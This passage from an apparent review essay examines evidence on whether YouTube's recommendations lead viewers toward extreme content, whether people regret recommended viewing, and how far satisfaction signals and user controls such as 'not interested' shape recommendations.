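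The videos showed much less sign of becoming more extreme. Along the up-next chain, the average slant of the very-right videos that very-right accounts watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and on the left it moved from −0.75 to −0.79. But this measure had little room to move, because it covered only videos in the account's own category. If a centrist account drifted into very-right videos, those videos wouldn't count towards the centrist average. The share of very-right recommendations is more informative. For very-right accounts, it rose to 1.7 times its starting level after one video and was about 1.3 times that level after twenty.

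Haroon and colleagues also checked the recommendations against a list of 4,150 problematic channels. These channels made up a growing share of recommendations further along the chain. The share never exceeded 2.5%, but over 32% of accounts encountered at least one such channel. Small chances add up over many videos; if each of 20 videos had an independent 2.5% chance of coming from a listed channel, the chance of encountering at least one would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The list is very broad, covering religious conservatives and socialists as well as white nationalists and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, so accounts that encountered a listed channel did not necessarily encounter extremism.

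Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) drew a stronger conclusion in an earlier version of this audit, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, reporting that YouTube directed people to "increasingly radical content", especially on the right. In the published version, they described the increase in extremity as not meaningful. Citing the earlier version as separate evidence of radicalisation counts one audit twice and relies on a conclusion the researchers later softened.

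The accounts also watched 100 political videos in a row from one part of the spectrum and then accepted whatever came next, which few people do. The results describe how YouTube responds to that behaviour, but real viewers mix political videos with others, such as music and hobby videos.

### Misleading videos

Audits of misinformation have to judge whether a video's claims are false, and most have tested one false belief at a time. According to Chen and colleagues, research after 2019 found that watching misleading videos on some subjects still led YouTube to recommend more of them, though they made up a small part of all recommendations. Audits found fewer misleading recommendations about COVID-19 vaccines than about other subjects, which Haroon and colleagues attribute to YouTube's efforts to stop promoting vaccine misinformation.

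In 2021, Tomlein and colleagues tested whether an account with a history of watching misinformation could stop being recommended more of it. They had automated accounts watch videos debunking the same false claims, and Haroon and colleagues report that this could "burst the bubble". The result shows that recommendations respond to a change in viewing, but because the accounts were scripted to watch the debunking videos, it doesn't show that a believer would choose to watch them.

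Haroon and colleagues automated a similar remedy for political slant in the 2022 version of their audit. Their program monitored an account's recommendations. When these became one-sided, it played videos in the background that it had learned would balance them. This worked on average, but less well for right-leaning accounts.

### Extreme from the first click

A recommender could show people a lot of extreme material without leading them to it gradually. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026), an audit of French election news, suggests something like this. The data came from January to April 2022, in the months before the first round of that year's presidential election. In more than 12,000 sessions, an automated browser with no history opened YouTube's French national news section, watched a random video for about five minutes, and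 let autoplay choose the next four.

Among politicians with a clear party label, those on the far left and far right received about 99% of the recommendations. Their share was already high at the first step and rose only slightly after that. Between the first and fifth steps, recommendations for news organisations fell, from about 96,000 to 74,000 for television channels and from 24,000 to 8,000 for newspapers. Recommendations for YouTube's own creators, a category that includes politicians, rose from 51,000 to 65,000.

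The exact number of recommendations for each political group is doubtful. Figeac and colleagues give 444,116 for the far left alone, but their source analysis contains only about 303,000 for all YouTube creators. Another of their analyses implies about 88,000 for the far left and 15,000 for the far right. The centre, moderate left and moderate right received very few on either count.

The audit can't separate any bias in the recommender from differences in what was available. If Jean-Luc Mélenchon, whom the study places on the far left, posted far more videos than centrist politicians or had a far larger YouTube audience, even a neutral system might recommend him more. Only nine of the 1,000 channels the researchers classified belonged to the left, centre or neutral categories. "Extreme" also means something different here than in the American studies. Mélenchon won about 22% of the vote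 that April, and a French voter who sees his videos during an election campaign hasn't necessarily encountered anything comparable to white nationalism.

### What real viewers watched

Panel studies track real people's viewing instead of using scripts. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), by some of the researchers who later ran the counterfactual experiment, followed the web browsing of more than 300,000 Americans. It covers 2016 to 2019, so it is one of the few sources on viewing before YouTube's changes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues report that the study found no increase in radical viewing, on average, over time or within longer sessions. People who watched radical videos also tended to visit similar websites outside YouTube.

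Haroon and colleagues cite the same study as showing that many users migrated from moderate to extreme videos. Both descriptions can be right if some people moved towards the extremes while others moved away or stopped watching. The people of most concern would then not show up in the average. However, the movement alone wouldn't show that recommendations caused it.

Chen and colleagues could look more closely because their browser extension recorded recommendations as well as what people watched. They followed 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020, including extra people who used YouTube heavily or had expressed resentment towards women or black people. They distinguished extremist channels from "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The alternative list includes Joe Rogan, who accounted for more than a fifth of the time people spent on alternative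 channels.

About 15% of participants watched at least one alternative video and 6% watched an extremist one. But 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6%, or about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones.

People who already subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of the views of alternative videos, and the equivalent figure for extremist videos was 85%. Roughly half of these views followed a visit to a page outside YouTube, such as a social network or a search engine, but so did 42% of the views of mainstream news videos. Extremist videos stood out more for which outside sites their viewers came from. Sites that moderate very little, such as Gab and 4chan, preceded 9.3% of the views of extremist videos.

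Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes directly, adding one condition at a time:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It was a more extreme type than the video just watched | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person didn't subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

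Only 1% of participants met all four conditions and reached an extremist video. This is good evidence that recommendations seldom led newcomers to such videos in 2020, at least on desktop computers.

But the share of visits understates how much a single event could matter. Suppose someone follows one recommendation to an extremist channel, subscribes, and watches 200 more of its videos. Only the first visit counts as a rabbit-hole visit in the table, because the other 200 came after the person subscribed. The share of participants is a better guide to how many people had such an encounter, though it doesn't show what they did next. If the 1% figure held for all American adults, more than 2.5 million people would have had one in about five months.

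Resentment towards women, which the researchers had measured in 2018, strongly predicted who watched alternative channels. In their model, expected viewing of these channels was 0.4 minutes a week for people with the lowest resentment scores and 383 minutes for those with the highest, though the upper figure must be imprecise because there were so few heavy viewers. The researchers measured attitudes before viewing, but many participants had probably used YouTube for years before 2018. Liu and colleagues note that even though subscriptions were important, recommendations could have first introduced people to the channels.

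### How audits reach opposite results

*Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) concluded that YouTube's recommender "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". That is compatible with nearly everything above, since a pathway can exist even if few people take it. But the audits also have conflicting results that careful wording can't reconcile, partly because of how researchers run them.

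In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) varied one part of the audit method at a time. They trained some accounts on 32 fringe videos, which averaged 25,000 views, and others on 32 popular videos about the same subjects, which averaged 5.9 million. Each account then watched an obscure or popular starting video and followed recommendations for ten steps. Comparison accounts ran at the same time, so changes on YouTube itself couldn't explain the differences.

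The starting video affected recommendations more than the whole training history did. For accounts trained on fringe videos, recommended videos averaged 4.9 million views after the popular starting video and 1.7 million after the obscure one. Chandio and colleagues call this a recency bias, meaning the latest video can outweigh dozens of earlier ones.

These results could support two seemingly opposite conclusions, depending on what the recommendations are compared with. The obscure starting video had 7,100 views, while the recommended videos averaged 1.7 million, about 240 times as many. A researcher comparing those two figures could correctly report that YouTube steers people from the fringe to the mainstream. But the same accounts got more obscure recommendations than accounts that started from a popular video, so it would also be correct to report that YouTube gives fringe viewers more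 obscure recommendations than other people get.

The number of steps an audit follows also affects how popular and varied it finds recommendations to be. At the first step, recommendations averaged 13.7 million views and were as varied as if they came equally from about 24 channels. By the tenth step, they averaged 6 million views and were as varied as if they came equally from about nine. In Pew's 2018 random walks, by contrast, recommendations became more popular with each step.

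Chandio and colleagues found no significant difference between logged-in accounts and browsers that only kept YouTube's cookies, or between watching 10% of a video and watching more. They present this as a way for researchers to save money. It would be safer to treat both questions as open, because each comparison used only four sets of recommendations per method. In one test of watch time, the plausible effect on average views ranged from a fall of 3.5 million to a rise of 1.5 million. Hosseinmardi and colleagues, by contrast, used logged-in accounts because they found that logged-out ones received different recommendations.

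### Copying a viewer, then letting YouTube choose

Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to avoid arbitrary viewing histories by copying real ones. Their data came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 4,583 had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. The researchers took 120-video stretches from these people's histories and grouped them using only the kind of news in the first 60 videos, so later behaviour couldn't influence who entered the experiment.

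The researchers selected 125 stretches of viewing, which they call focal users: 32 with mostly centrist news and 93 with varying amounts of far-right video. Only 1.12% of all stretches had far-right viewing diets, so a random sample of 125 would have contained one or two. Because heavy viewers were scarce, some people probably contributed more than one stretch.

For each focal user, four logged-in accounts played the same first 60 videos. One account then played the next 60 videos the user had watched, while the other three followed recommendations by the rules described earlier. The random picks came from the top 30 sidebar videos and the top 15 homepage videos. The researchers repeated this two or three times for most focal users, because identical accounts don't receive identical recommendations.

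Every video took the partisan score of its channel, with positive numbers on the right. The scores averaged zero and had a standard deviation, a measure of their typical spread, of 0.08. A video counted as far right if it scored more than two standard deviations above zero. The main result is the difference between the person's choices and each rule:

gap = score of what the person watched − score of what the rule-following account watched

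| Rule | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Up-next video | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random sidebar video | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random homepage video | 0.047 | 0.59 |

All three gaps are positive, so people watched more partisan videos than the accounts that followed recommendations did. The figures come from a regression that also adjusts for the politics of the first 60 videos. Each additional far-right video among those 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so the recommendations differed most from people's own choices among those who had watched the most far-right videos.

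Additional tests gave similar results for far-left viewers and for accounts that subscribed to the heaviest viewers' three favourite channels. The pattern also held after bursts of far-right viewing, which had predicted more partisan viewing later in earlier panel data. In this experiment, a burst widened the gap between the person's viewing and the recommendations. This suggests that the person's interests had changed more than the recommendations had, rather than that YouTube was overreacting to the burst.

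The gap also did not change significantly over the 60 videos. This is weaker evidence against a rabbit hole than it appears. The regression tracks the distance between the person and the account, so it would show no change if both became more extreme at the same rate. The published estimate is also rounded to 0.000 per video, so the actual estimate could be as high as 0.0005. Over 60 videos, that would add up to 0.03, about the size of the up-next gap.

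In a second experiment, accounts played either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar looked as it would have if the account had played only centrist videos, regardless of the length of the far-right history. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still included a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. Since the sidebar depends mostly on the current video, much of its change may be a response to the new videos rather than a result of the earlier history losing influence.

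### What the gap does and doesn't measure

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that recommendations, if anything, moderate what people watch. Their experiment is strong evidence against one popular version of the rabbit hole, in which YouTube leads a passive viewer towards ever more extreme videos. After copying a person's viewing, an account that followed only YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan material than that person went on to watch. This gap appeared even though people selected for heavy far-right viewing in one period would be expected to watch somewhat less of it in the next, which should have narrowed the gap.

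But the experiment still lacks the comparison the claim requires, because the person was using YouTube with its recommender on and may have found some of the most partisan videos through recommendations.

Suppose every page offers a viewer two far-right videos scoring 0.2 and eight neutral ones scoring 0, and she always picks a far-right one. Without recommendations, she would have searched for videos and watched a milder mix.

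| How she or the account finds videos | Average partisan score |
|---|---|
| Viewer searching, without recommendations | 0.10 |
| Viewer choosing from the recommendations | 0.20 |
| Account picking recommendations at random | 0.04 |

In the experiment, a comparison of the last two rows would show that the recommendations were 0.16 more moderate than the viewer. Yet they would have doubled the partisanship of what she watched, from 0.10 to 0.20, because a list that is moderate on average can still supply extreme videos to someone who wants them.

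Blind clicking can mislead in the opposite direction. In a simulation by some of the same researchers, described by Chandio and colleagues, simulated viewers who always took the next recommendation saw more and more niche material, but those who chose what they would enjoy did not. Blind clicking is useful for examining the recommendations, but it doesn't reliably predict what people do with them.

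Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap "user preference", but YouTube had been making recommendations to these viewers for years, and any tastes or subscriptions they acquired that way count as their own preference. Giving the accounts the same 60 videos matches the viewers' recent histories but doesn't remove the recommender's influence on those histories. A real viewer's page may also have reflected a much longer record than 60 videos, so the accounts may have seen milder recommendations than the viewer did.

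The researchers list several limits to their study. The panel covers desktop computers only, and the results apply to YouTube after 2019. To fit several months of viewing into two or three days, the researchers halved the accounts' watch times and pauses and capped them at 10 and 20 minutes, respectively. The accounts ran in early 2023, after the people they copied had done their viewing. Scoring whole channels misses differences between videos on the same channel. The main analysis left out the roughly 20% of videos that had no score, though the researchers repeated it with estimated scores.

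To estimate the effects of recommendations, researchers have to change them for real people. The background-news experiment did this and changed what people watched. The filter-bubble experiments by Liu and colleagues also changed what people watched, but had little effect on their opinions after one session. Neither study was designed to lead people towards extremist channels, which would be hard to justify ethically.

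### Rare viewers and average effects

People worry that a moderate viewer will become a committed extremist, but such a case is easy to miss in an average. If recommendations made 999 viewers slightly more moderate and turned one into an extremist, the average effect would be moderating.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues sampled heavily from far-right viewers, so people who mostly watch music and sport don't dominate their results. But those far-right viewers already had that interest when the experiment began, and only 32 of the focal users had centrist diets. If recommendations would lead one centrist viewer in 100 towards the extremes, a random sample of 32 would have a 72% chance of including none of these people, and 60 videos might be too few to reveal the change. Chen and colleagues had more participants and tracked them for longer, but the 1% who followed a recommendation to an extremist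 video without subscribing to any extremist channel were only about a dozen people.

Recommendations may have made it easier for the small audience that already watches extremist channels to keep watching them, even if YouTube did little to lead them there. When participants in that study watched an extremist video, 41% of the recommendations beside it were for other extremist videos. The heaviest viewers of extremist channels spent a median of 16 hours a week on YouTube, compared with 0.2 hours for participants as a whole, so they saw such lists often. The forgetting experiment suggests that the sidebar recommendations would change if these viewers switched to other videos. It can't show whether the extremist recommendations made them less likely to switch, because a script did the switching.

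## Whether people want what they end up watching

Many people want to change how they use YouTube. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) surveyed 606 Americans who used YouTube at least once a month. The invitation mentioned their watching habits but not changing them. Even so, 40% said they were already trying to take more control over how they spent their time on YouTube, and another 8% planned to start within a month. Another 45% said they already felt in control.

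The wording may have inflated the 40%, since few people like to say they don't want more control. The answers to an open question about what they would change are more informative. Of the 817 goals people listed, 37% were to spend less time on YouTube and 5% were to spend more. About half were to watch more of certain kinds of video (28%), most often educational ones, or less of others (23%). Only 3–4% mentioned recommendations.

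Watch time is a poor guide to whether people reach goals like these. If Ruth swapped an hour of axe restoration videos for an hour of Spanish lessons, she would get what she wanted and her watch time would stay the same.

### Why watching more can leave people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a bowl of chips to illustrate the problem. A guest at a party finishes the bowl, so the host refills it. The guest finishes that too, and goes home wishing they had eaten less. The host wanted to please the guest, but judged what the guest wanted by what they ate.

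Kleinberg and colleagues think platforms can cause regretted screen time even without the profit motive that people often blame. A platform that cared only about its users' happiness would still misjudge what they wanted if it learned this only from what they did.

One model treats each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self watches the next video if it is tempting at that moment, while the reflective self cares about whether the video is worth the time. The platform can measure only the user's total watching, which results from both selves.

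A simplified version shows how this works. Let k be the number of videos that the reflective self would be glad to watch this evening, v the value of each, and c the value of whatever else she could do in the time one video takes. Once the worthwhile videos run out, the reflective self wants to stop. But after each video there is a probability p that the impulsive self plays another. The expected number of extra videos is then:

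p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p)

This gives the length of the session and its value to the reflective self:

videos watched = k + p/(1 − p)

value = kv − c × (videos watched)

With invented values of 5 for v and 2 for c, four different feeds give these results:

| Feed | Worthwhile videos (k) | Chance of one more (p) | Videos watched | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present feed | 3 | 50% | 4 | 7 |
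| More compulsive | 3 | 80% | 7 | 1 |
| Better videos | 6 | 50% | 7 | 16 |
| Very compulsive | 3 | 90% | 12 | −9 |

Making the feed more compulsive lengthens a session from four videos to seven and cuts the session's value from 7 to 1. Finding better videos also lengthens the session to seven videos, but raises its value to 16. An engineer who measured only the number of videos watched could not tell these two changes apart.

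The very compulsive feed leaves the reflective self worse off than having no feed. If she can foresee this and can choose whether to open the app, she will stay away. With these numbers, that happens once p passes about 82%. Viewing therefore rises as the feed gets more compulsive, then drops to zero when she deletes the app. A company testing small changes for a week or two would probably see the rise first.

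Autoplay is one way to raise p. In the Netflix experiment described earlier, people who turned it off had shorter sessions. This fits the model, but it doesn't show whether they would have regretted the extra viewing.

The model's most debatable assumption is that only the reflective self's judgement counts. Suppose we also count the impulsive self's enjoyment of each extra video, e. The present feed is then worth 7 + e, and the more compulsive one is worth 1 + 4e. The compulsive feed is worth more if e is greater than 2, the value of the time a video takes. So anyone who thinks Ruth's fun with the axe videos was worth more than what she would otherwise have done can accept the rest of the model and still think the longer session was good for her.

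### What people regret

One way to find out how people feel about their viewing on reflection is to ask them later which sessions they regret. Guo, Fu and colleagues did this for a week with 17 Android users in the United States in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2025). In a sample of sessions, an app on participants' phones prompted them to say why they had opened whatever they were using, then took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight each evening, they reviewed the screenshots and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they regretted each session.

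The detailed analysis covers 34,313 screenshots, or about 50 hours of use, from Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit, but not YouTube. A language model sorted the screenshots by activity, and its labels matched those of human coders on about 80% of a test sample.

Guo and colleagues found that people regretted sessions spent mostly on recommended content more than sessions spent mostly on messaging, searching or posts from accounts they followed, but not significantly more than sessions spent mostly reading comments. A session's share of recommended content also predicted regret after the researchers controlled for session length, the app, and the person's reason for opening it. The shares of comments and of posts from followed accounts did too, so recommendation can't be the only thing people dislike about these feeds.

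A person's reason for opening an app mattered a great deal. Across all kinds of phone use, people most regretted sessions they had started without any goal, followed by those they had started in order to browse social media. Guo and colleagues also looked at what happened when people opened a social media app to communicate with someone and got sidetracked:

| Type of session | Sessions | Average regret (1–7) |
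|---|---|---|
| Meant to communicate and did only that | 46 | 2.87 |
| Meant to communicate but did other things too | 90 | 3.02 |
| Meant to browse social media | 181 | 3.95 |

Getting sidetracked was common, but it added only 0.15 points of regret. One would expect a much larger increase if feeds did harm mainly by pulling people away from their plans. The comparison may understate the harm, because a session counted as sidetracked if even one screenshot showed something other than messaging. Someone who only glanced at one post before reading a friend's message would have had little to regret.

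Nobody controlled what these 17 people saw, so the study can't show that recommendations caused the regret. People who are putting off work may turn to a recommended feed because it takes no effort, and they might have regretted that half-hour however they had spent it. Asking about intentions beforehand partly addresses this problem, but "no specific goal" could describe either a pleasant break or avoiding a deadline.

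### Feeling in control on YouTube

SwitchTube tested the effect of the design more directly. It grew out of earlier research, also led by Lukoff, on YouTube's mobile app. Users had said that homepage recommendations often gave them short-term satisfaction, while search did more for their personal goals. Recommendations and autoplay weakened their sense of agency, the feeling that they start and direct their own actions. In 13 design sessions, people preferred a search-focused page when they had something particular in mind and a recommendation-focused page when they just wanted to relax.

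Lukoff and colleagues then built three versions of an Android app for watching YouTube videos. One version, Explore, opened on an endless page of recommendations, showed related videos under the player and started the next video automatically. Focus opened on a search bar and had no autoplay or related videos. It showed homepage recommendations only if the user turned on a category such as music. The third version, Switch, let people move between Explore and Focus.

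The 46 participants came from the survey, and all were trying to change their YouTube use or planned to soon. They used each version for a week. About half started with Explore and half with Focus, and everyone used Switch last. The app prompted them to rate the session from 1 to 7 when they left. The table gives medians.

| | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
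| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Support for personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes in the app per week | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Videos started per week | 16.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Minutes per video | 6.6 | 10.6 | 9.1 |

Focus scored higher than Explore on all three ratings, by 0.5 to 0.9 points. Dividing each test statistic by the square root of the number of participants gives an effect size of about 0.4 in every case, which is usually considered moderate. All three differences were statistically significant. (The paper prints a p-value of 0.14 for the feeling of control, which would not be significant, but the test statistic implies about 0.014, so this looks like a misprint.)

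Lukoff and colleagues had expected people to spend less time in Focus, but the median time was 28 minutes a week higher than in Explore. People started fewer videos and watched each one for longer. One participant, who spent more time in Focus, said that "the quality of it felt better". In the two-selves model, Focus looks more like the feed with better videos than like a feed that cuts viewing short.

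The time difference is weaker evidence than the ratings. Lukoff and colleagues reported it without a statistical test, and SwitchTube was a small part of participants' viewing. Before the experiment, participants' median estimate of their time in YouTube's own app was 87 minutes a day. Explore was a poor copy of that app, so people who wanted recommendations may have gone to YouTube for them and used SwitchTube for searching. Nobody measured what participants watched on YouTube during the three weeks.

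A bigger problem is that Explore did not use YouTube's recommender. The researchers couldn't get personalised recommendations from YouTube's API, so the homepage showed the most popular videos in the country. They also added "viral" to every search in Explore to fill the results with distractions. One man looking for Spanish-language music videos couldn't find them. Explore's low scores therefore partly reflect search results that the researchers deliberately made worse.

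Lukoff and colleagues expect that personalised recommendations would have made Explore more satisfying but less helpful to people's goals. Similarly, in the two-week TikTok trial described earlier, people with a less personalised feed enjoyed it less but felt more in control. If the same is true of YouTube, removing its recommendations would mean trading some enjoyment for more control, a trade-off that SwitchTube's participants didn't face.

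The results for Switch suggest that people want recommendations at some times and not at others. Participants moved between its Focus and Explore modes a median of 8.5 times in the week. Some searched for a video in Focus, watched it, and then turned on Explore to look for related ones. Switch was significantly more satisfying than Focus. It also scored higher on control and goals, but those differences could be due to chance. Because everyone used Switch last, practice with the app may have raised its scores.

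### When stated interests and clicks disagree

Ratings measure how people feel about a session, not whether their choices match what they said they wanted. Researchers have compared choices with stated wants more closely for news and social media than for video, so the next three comparisons come from outside video.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, the study of young adults mentioned earlier, participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, giving more to the kinds of post they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but they hadn't reacted to such posts any more often than to the others.

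The 20 people in the final sample then built a feed for an imagined person. Their feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But the engagement feed ranked posts by total Facebook reactions, without personalisation, so a real recommender might have come closer to what participants wanted.

The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers screened out everyone who didn't have one. The test for a gap was also generous, since people qualified if they reacted to a low-quality post after giving that type of post one coin or none. Splitting ten coins evenly among eight posts would give each only 1.25, so giving a post one coin hardly counts as rejecting it.

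*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examined six months of records from a mobile news app whose users choose their favourite topics when they join. Among 698 users, the category they clicked most was one of their stated interests 77% of the time. When Park shuffled the stated interests among users, the figure was still 62%, so much of the agreement comes from many people choosing and reading the same popular topics.

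People's stated interests matched their three most-clicked categories much less closely. Park measured the overlap by dividing the number of categories on both lists by the number on either. If someone states four interests and two of them are among her three most-clicked categories, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. The average was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for shuffled interests. Some of the mismatch comes from limited data, because a person who clicks on two articles can't show many interests. Among people with at least ten clicks, the average was 0.31.

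The app's recommender does not explain most of this gap. On days when Park had a record of the personalised list, 11.3% of the articles people clicked were on it, compared with about 9.1% expected by chance. Nearly two-thirds of all clicks came from the headline sections. People's reading can evidently differ from their stated interests even when a personalised list accounts for few of their clicks, perhaps because of the day's news or the app's layout.

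Recommendation plays a larger part on Twitter. Park cites Milli and colleagues (2025), who found that the posts people engage with can differ from the ones they say they want. Engagement ranking treats what people engage with as a measure of what they say they want.

### Counting abandoned videos differently

If clicks and minutes watched are poor measures of what people want, a platform could train its recommender on something else. Two recent experiments on Chinese video services tested this and found different effects on viewing time.

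The first dealt with videos that people start and then give up on. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) use "tolerance" to mean carrying on for a while with a video you don't really want. In one of their surveys, with 2,879 valid responses collected through a Chinese software developers' site, 59% said they felt frustrated or that they had wasted time when this happened. That figure is probably too high, because the question described a disappointing experience and then asked whether it was disappointing.

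The video service they worked with had been training its recommender to treat every click as a success. Zou and colleagues changed this for videos of which a viewer watched a smaller share than they usually did. In one version, such videos counted as failures, just like videos nobody clicked. In the other, they counted as weak successes:

training error = −Σ log ŷ (watched at least as much as usual) − Σ β log ŷ (clicked but watched less than usual) − Σ log(1 − ŷ) (not clicked)

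Here ŷ is the predicted probability of success. The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the further a viewer falls below their usual share. A video that someone leaves almost at once therefore does little to increase recommendations of similar videos.

Each of the four test groups had 80,000 users, and the tests ran for seven days. The share of users who came back the next day rose by an average of 0.67% in one test and 0.36% in another, while the time people spent watching fell. Zou and colleagues suggest that people hadn't valued the lost minutes. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask users how satisfied they were.

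The gains in return visits are also small compared with the expected random variation. If half of the users normally come back, chance alone would typically move the difference between two groups of 80,000 by about a quarter of a percentage point on any one day. Averaging over a week reduces this noise, and the return rate improved in both rounds of testing, but a longer test would be more convincing. The definition of an abandoned video is rough too, because everyone sometimes watches less than their own average, for example when they find what they need in the first minute of a tutorial.

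### Training a recommender on questionnaires

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the second experiment, which trained a short-video recommender on viewers' answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" Viewers could tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" without leaving the video. Most of the researchers work for Kuaishou, one of China's largest short-video companies.

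YouTube also trains on survey answers, but Li and colleagues give much more detail about how few there are. The platform shows the survey question in about 0.5% of views and gets a response to fewer than 2% of those questions, which is at most one answer for every 10,000 views. In ordinary training, the clicks and viewing times from the other 9,999 views would far outweigh that answer.

Li and colleagues therefore added a small separate part to the model and trained it only on the questionnaires, to score videos that people called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying. A further training step uses pairs of such videos to adjust the main model's scores the same way. The main model still learns from clicks and viewing time, and it alone produces the final ranking.

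They tested the new system for a week in two parts of the platform, using 5.1% of its main traffic:

| Change compared with the existing system | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |

Satisfaction and watch time rose together, so a platform doesn't always have to give up watch time to make viewers more satisfied. Some of the gain may have come from the new system having more parameters than the old one, as it did with the expert networks in YouTube's ranking model.

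The result is limited evidence about the reflective self because people answered the question about a single video while they were still watching it, after at least seven seconds or half of the video. Li and colleagues chose the question to capture people's immediate experience rather than their long-term interests or values. Like YouTube's star ratings, the answers can't show whether Ruth is happy with her evening as a whole, and a recommender trained on them might only find her more good axe videos.

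Zou and colleagues' experiment and this one also show why viewing time can rise or fall as satisfaction improves. Removing videos that people give up on can shorten a session, and adding videos they like can lengthen it.

### The case for trusting what people do

There are good reasons to be sceptical of what people say they want. Ruth can easily tell a researcher that she wants to learn Spanish, but watching a lesson takes twenty minutes. Her stated preference may describe the person she would like to be, and a feed based on it could be full of worthy videos she never opens. The coin experiment is especially open to this objection because participants gave up nothing by choosing reliable news and never had to read it.

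The SwitchTube ratings are more reliable. People gave them just after using the app, and they rated their satisfaction with the session they had just finished. An idealised self-image might raise the score for personal goals in a version named Focus, but it is harder to see why it would also raise satisfaction. However, all the participants had already said they wanted to change their habits, so someone who is happy to let YouTube choose might have preferred Explore.

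Survey answers are also few, and the response bias described earlier may distort them. The bias matters less in a randomised comparison, because it should affect both groups similarly unless the change being tested alters who answers. In the Kuaishou team's test, the rate at which people gave a positive or negative answer rose by 1.6% to 1.7%, which is larger than most of the changes in the answers themselves. Part of the apparent gain in satisfaction could therefore come from a different mix of respondents. This problem doesn't affect the rise in watch time, which was measured without the questionnaires.

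People may regret what they watch simply because they feel guilty about leisure. Someone brought up to think of television as a waste of time may regret an evening of YouTube however much they enjoyed it. Guo and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which people feel guilty about all leisure. As far as the study could detect, people who opened an app to be entertained regretted it no more than people who were looking for information. They regretted browsing social media more than either, and using an app with no goal most of all. If people felt guilty about leisure in general, they would probably have regretted entertainment more than looking for information. But people may have learned to feel guilty about social media in particular, and participants knew that researchers would see their answers.

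The most common argument for revealed preference is that people keep coming back to YouTube, and would leave if it made them miserable. Returning is better evidence than watch time, because people can decide whether to open an app with a clearer head than whether to watch one more video. In the two-selves model, though, returning shows only that a session is worth more than nothing. The user comes back to the present feed, worth 7, and to the more compulsive one, worth 1. She would also come back to the one with better videos, worth 16, if anyone offered it.

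Even that limited conclusion holds only if the reflective self decides when to open the app. Zou and colleagues point out that people may return out of habit or because they have no good alternative. One participant in Guo and colleagues' study described opening Instagram as a habit "for no reason". Someone who needs to learn how to change a tyre may go back to YouTube because it has the video, whatever they think of its recommendations.

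These objections barely weaken the finding that more viewing doesn't reliably mean greater satisfaction. In Zou and colleagues' test, return visits and viewing time moved in opposite directions, and neither measure depends on what people say about themselves. The link between recommended content and regret is less certain because it comes from 17 people who chose their own feeds, although it doesn't seem to be just guilt about leisure.

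There is even less evidence that people get less of what they want with YouTube's recommendations than without them. Guo and colleagues didn't include YouTube in their detailed analysis, and SwitchTube used a list of popular videos instead of YouTube's recommender.

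## Whether viewers can correct their recommendations

When Ruth marked a wrestling clip "not interested" on her homepage, she told YouTube about a dislike it could otherwise only have guessed from how long she watches. Pressing a reject button is the clearest kind of stated preference because it concerns a particular video that YouTube has just offered. But it doesn't show whether she was tired of that clip, the channel, or wrestling in general, and we can't judge whether the button worked without knowing which she meant.

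### The controls YouTube offers

YouTube describes the controls on one help page and gives instructions for using them on another, *Manage your recommendations and search results*.

| Control | What the company says it does |
|---|---|
| Dislike | Helps the system decide what to avoid recommending |
| "Not interested" | Does the same, and lets the viewer give a reason |
| "Don't recommend channel" | Signals that the viewer probably didn't enjoy the channel (first page), or makes sure its videos don't appear (second page) |
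| Remove a video from watch history | May reduce the chance of similar recommendations |
| Turn off watch history | Stops later viewing from influencing recommendations |

YouTube's app also lets people ask for fewer Shorts on the homepage, but there is no documented way to exclude a subject or keyword (PPC Land, 2026).

Viewers can select "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" from a menu beside each recommended video. To undo either choice, they have to delete the feedback through My Activity, a separate Google page. They have to open a video to dislike it.

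### Mozilla's placebo button

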